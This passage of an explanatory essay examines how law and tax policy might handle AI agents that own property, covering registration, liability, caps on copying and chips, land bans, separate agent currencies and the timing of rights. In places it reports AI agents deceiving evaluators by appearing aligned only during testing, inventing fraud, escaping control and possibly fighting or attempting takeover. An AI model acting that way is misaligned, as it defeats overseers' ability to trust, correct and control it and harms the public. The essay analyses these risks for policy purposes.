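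Nobody has a reliable way of measuring consciousness, so the tiers would be hard to apply. They also have little to do with economic danger, because an agent can outbid people for farmland without being conscious. According to the preprint, the word "slavery" is likely to create pressure for better treatment, so agents' status as property may not protect people permanently.

### Registration and liability

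Suing or taxing someone requires knowing who they are. Hadfield and Koh note that China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and that companies have to register before they can use the courts. AI agents have no such system. A government could require agents to register, and refuse to enforce any contract that an unregistered agent signs.

The simplest rule would make a person or company legally responsible for whatever each agent does. Courts may resist this, because the law seldom holds people responsible for things they couldn't have foreseen or prevented. If a woman tells an agent to make $1 million and it invents a new kind of fraud, it isn't obvious that she should pay. Hadfield and Koh think new liability rules may be necessary. If owners had to pay regardless, they would choose and supervise their agents more carefully, but some would stop using them.

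An unowned agent has no owner to hold liable for the harm it causes, so it would need assets of its own that a court could seize. Suppose an agent has $10,000 and can save money with a shortcut that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected loss to other people is $10,000, but the agent can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that knew about the shortcut would charge at least $10,000 extra to cover it.

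Registration works badly if agents can drop a bad record and start again under a new name. But Hadfield and Koh also warn that banning an agent forever for one accidental breach may be wasteful. They suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law and finance, and approved platforms where someone can monitor trades.

Registration rules can disappear quickly. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small American companies to report who owns or controls them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

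### Limits on copying, land and politics

Salib and Goldstein want AI agents to be able to own property, but they oppose giving them rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets. An agent that quickly became much more capable could upset any balance of power, and with full privacy it could do so unnoticed.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to agents' property rights, so that an agent that broke the rules could lose its money or its right to trade. Agents would have to record what they use computing power for, share copies of their software with regulators, and stay out of weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein even consider forbidding agents to get better at some tasks that people still do best. They want severe penalties based on how much a breach would help an agent escape control, because the breach may not have hurt anyone yet.

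A limit on copying keeps human wages up and also makes each agent more profitable. If the limit holds the price of an AI hour at $50 and the running cost is $1, an agent that works 8,000 hours a year earns a profit of $392,000. Most of that money goes to the public if the government auctions permits to run agents, but the agents or their owners keep it if the government gives the permits away.

Limiting the number of agents wouldn't be enough, because one agent running on ten times as many chips might do the work of ten. A limit on chips or electricity would be harder to evade. But a country that set such a limit would give up the work that additional agents could have done, and it might lose business to a country without one.

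Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a ban on selling land to AI systems, but it could weaken over time, as a similar ban has in Mexico. The Mexican constitution forbids foreigners to own land near the coast and the borders, so a foreigner who wants a beach house has a Mexican bank hold the title in a renewable 50-year trust. An AI agent could use a similar trust, or a 999-year lease, unless the law also limited those.

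Keeping agents from voting requires no new law, but restricting their political spending is harder. American law bars most foreigners from spending money on elections, and the Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2012, which offers a precedent for restricting agents. But an agent that acts through an American company could claim the company's right to political speech. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AI. They point out that if politics is mainly a contest over public money, giving agents the vote means promising them some of that money, and people lose whatever the agents gain.

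### A separate economy for agents

Agents could also trade in markets of their own. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, call this a sandbox economy in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Its most important feature, in their account, is its permeability, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

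Their main worry is a crisis that spreads too fast for people to react. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse. If agents paid each other in a special currency, and people supervised its exchange for dollars, a similar crash among agents might do less harm to the rest of the economy.

A separate currency for agents could in principle protect land as well, but the limits on spending it would have to cover data centres too. If agents could spend their earnings on computing time but not on fields, they couldn't outbid a farmer themselves. But computing time needs electricity and buildings, so the company selling it to them would have a strong reason to bid for the field to meet their demand.

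Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to exchange something with people to be of value to them. But any such exchange can also let problems spread from the agents' market to the human economy. No single company or country decides how separate the two economies will be. A bank that refuses to exchange the agents' currency loses the fees to one that will, so separation requires many institutions to agree on it and keep to it.

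### Early or late

The cautious view is that AI agents should get property only after people have good reason to trust their aims. This avoids making a dangerous agent rich. But it requires a test of trustworthiness, and any agent that wanted property would have a reason to pass, whatever its aims. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models appeared to share people's goals only during testing.

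Salib and Goldstein would grant rights earlier, to build trust while agents are still weak. The best objection they can think of is that once agents have contracts, savings and business partners, people may find it very hard to take their rights away. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would need to do so only after agents had done something frightening, and that the public would then unite against the agents.

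That is plausible for an attempted takeover, but not for a slow loss. If people gradually sold their land to agents, no single year's sales would frighten anyone. This reply also conflicts somewhat with the argument about trust, because agents have less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw. A rule that withdrew rights only from agents that had attacked people would reduce the conflict, but a frightened public might want to withdraw them from other agents too.

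A government could give agents rights that expire instead of permanent ones. For example, a law could let agents hold property other than land, up to a fixed value, for ten years, and the legislature would have to vote to renew it. If the legislature were deadlocked, or agents' lobbyists could block new laws, these rights would lapse, whereas permanent rights would stay in place. Agents might trust such an offer less, but people could set its terms while they still own nearly everything.

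### What the limits would cost

Salib and Goldstein's argument that unowned agents would make the economy grow faster is also an argument against limits. If it's right, a strict ban on agent property could leave people with a large share of a much smaller economy. This objection is much stronger against a cap on chips, which directly reduces what the economy can produce, than against a tax on land rent, which hardly does. Someone who takes the objection seriously should prefer taxes on rent to caps and want any cap to have a clear purpose, such as slowing the growth in agent numbers while a public fund buys assets.

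The other objection is that agents might fight rules that leave them with too little. In the trading game described earlier, an agent that values next year's income 5% less than this year's prefers peace if a year's trade brings in more than 5% of what it could gain from an attack. With a 25% tax on the trade, that threshold rises to about 6.7% before tax, and with a 90% tax it rises to 50%. If agents can't keep anything, trade gives them no reason for peace. So a moderate tax should add little to the danger, while confiscation could add a lot. This applies to agents that have their own goals and might win a fight. For weaker agents, a strict limit may make people safer, since an agent with no money can't buy weapons.

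### Rules that are hard to undo

All these rules need someone to enforce them. A tax office has to collect the money, a court has to cancel the illegal land sale, and a government has to pass the revenue on to people. If officials come to depend on agents or their owners for revenue, they may stop enforcing the rules even if the laws stay the same. Irwin and colleagues therefore want to introduce their tax before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

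Governments usually adopt major reforms only after the economy has changed. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added taxes as responses, sometimes late, to major economic changes. People who wait until AI agents do most of the work may no longer have the power to demand such reforms.

Putting the most important rules where a simple majority can't remove them would help. Alaska did this with part of its oil money. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create a permanent fund, and the government may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has also paid residents a yearly dividend, but only under ordinary law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The fund survived intact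 because the constitution protected it, but the dividend had no such protection. A public fund created in response to AI would need to protect both its principal and its payments to residents.

Making a rule hard to change also makes mistakes hard to correct. If a constitution banned AI agents from owning any property, and trade with them later proved to be the best way to keep the peace, people might be unable to lift the ban in time. It would be safer for the constitution to guarantee the result people care about, such as a minimum share of national income for everyone, and leave the choice of taxes and limits to ordinary law.

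Rules are also much easier to enforce when they cover things that are hard to hide. Anyone can see a field or a power station, and advanced chips come from a small number of factories, but tokens, copies of software and secret agreements between agents are far easier to hide. A fairly weak government could enforce a tax on land or electricity, while a limit on copying would need inspectors who understand the technology and haven't been bribed. But even the simplest land tax needs a police force that will act against a rich owner who refuses to pay, and if that force consists of AI agents, enforcement depends on whose orders they follow.
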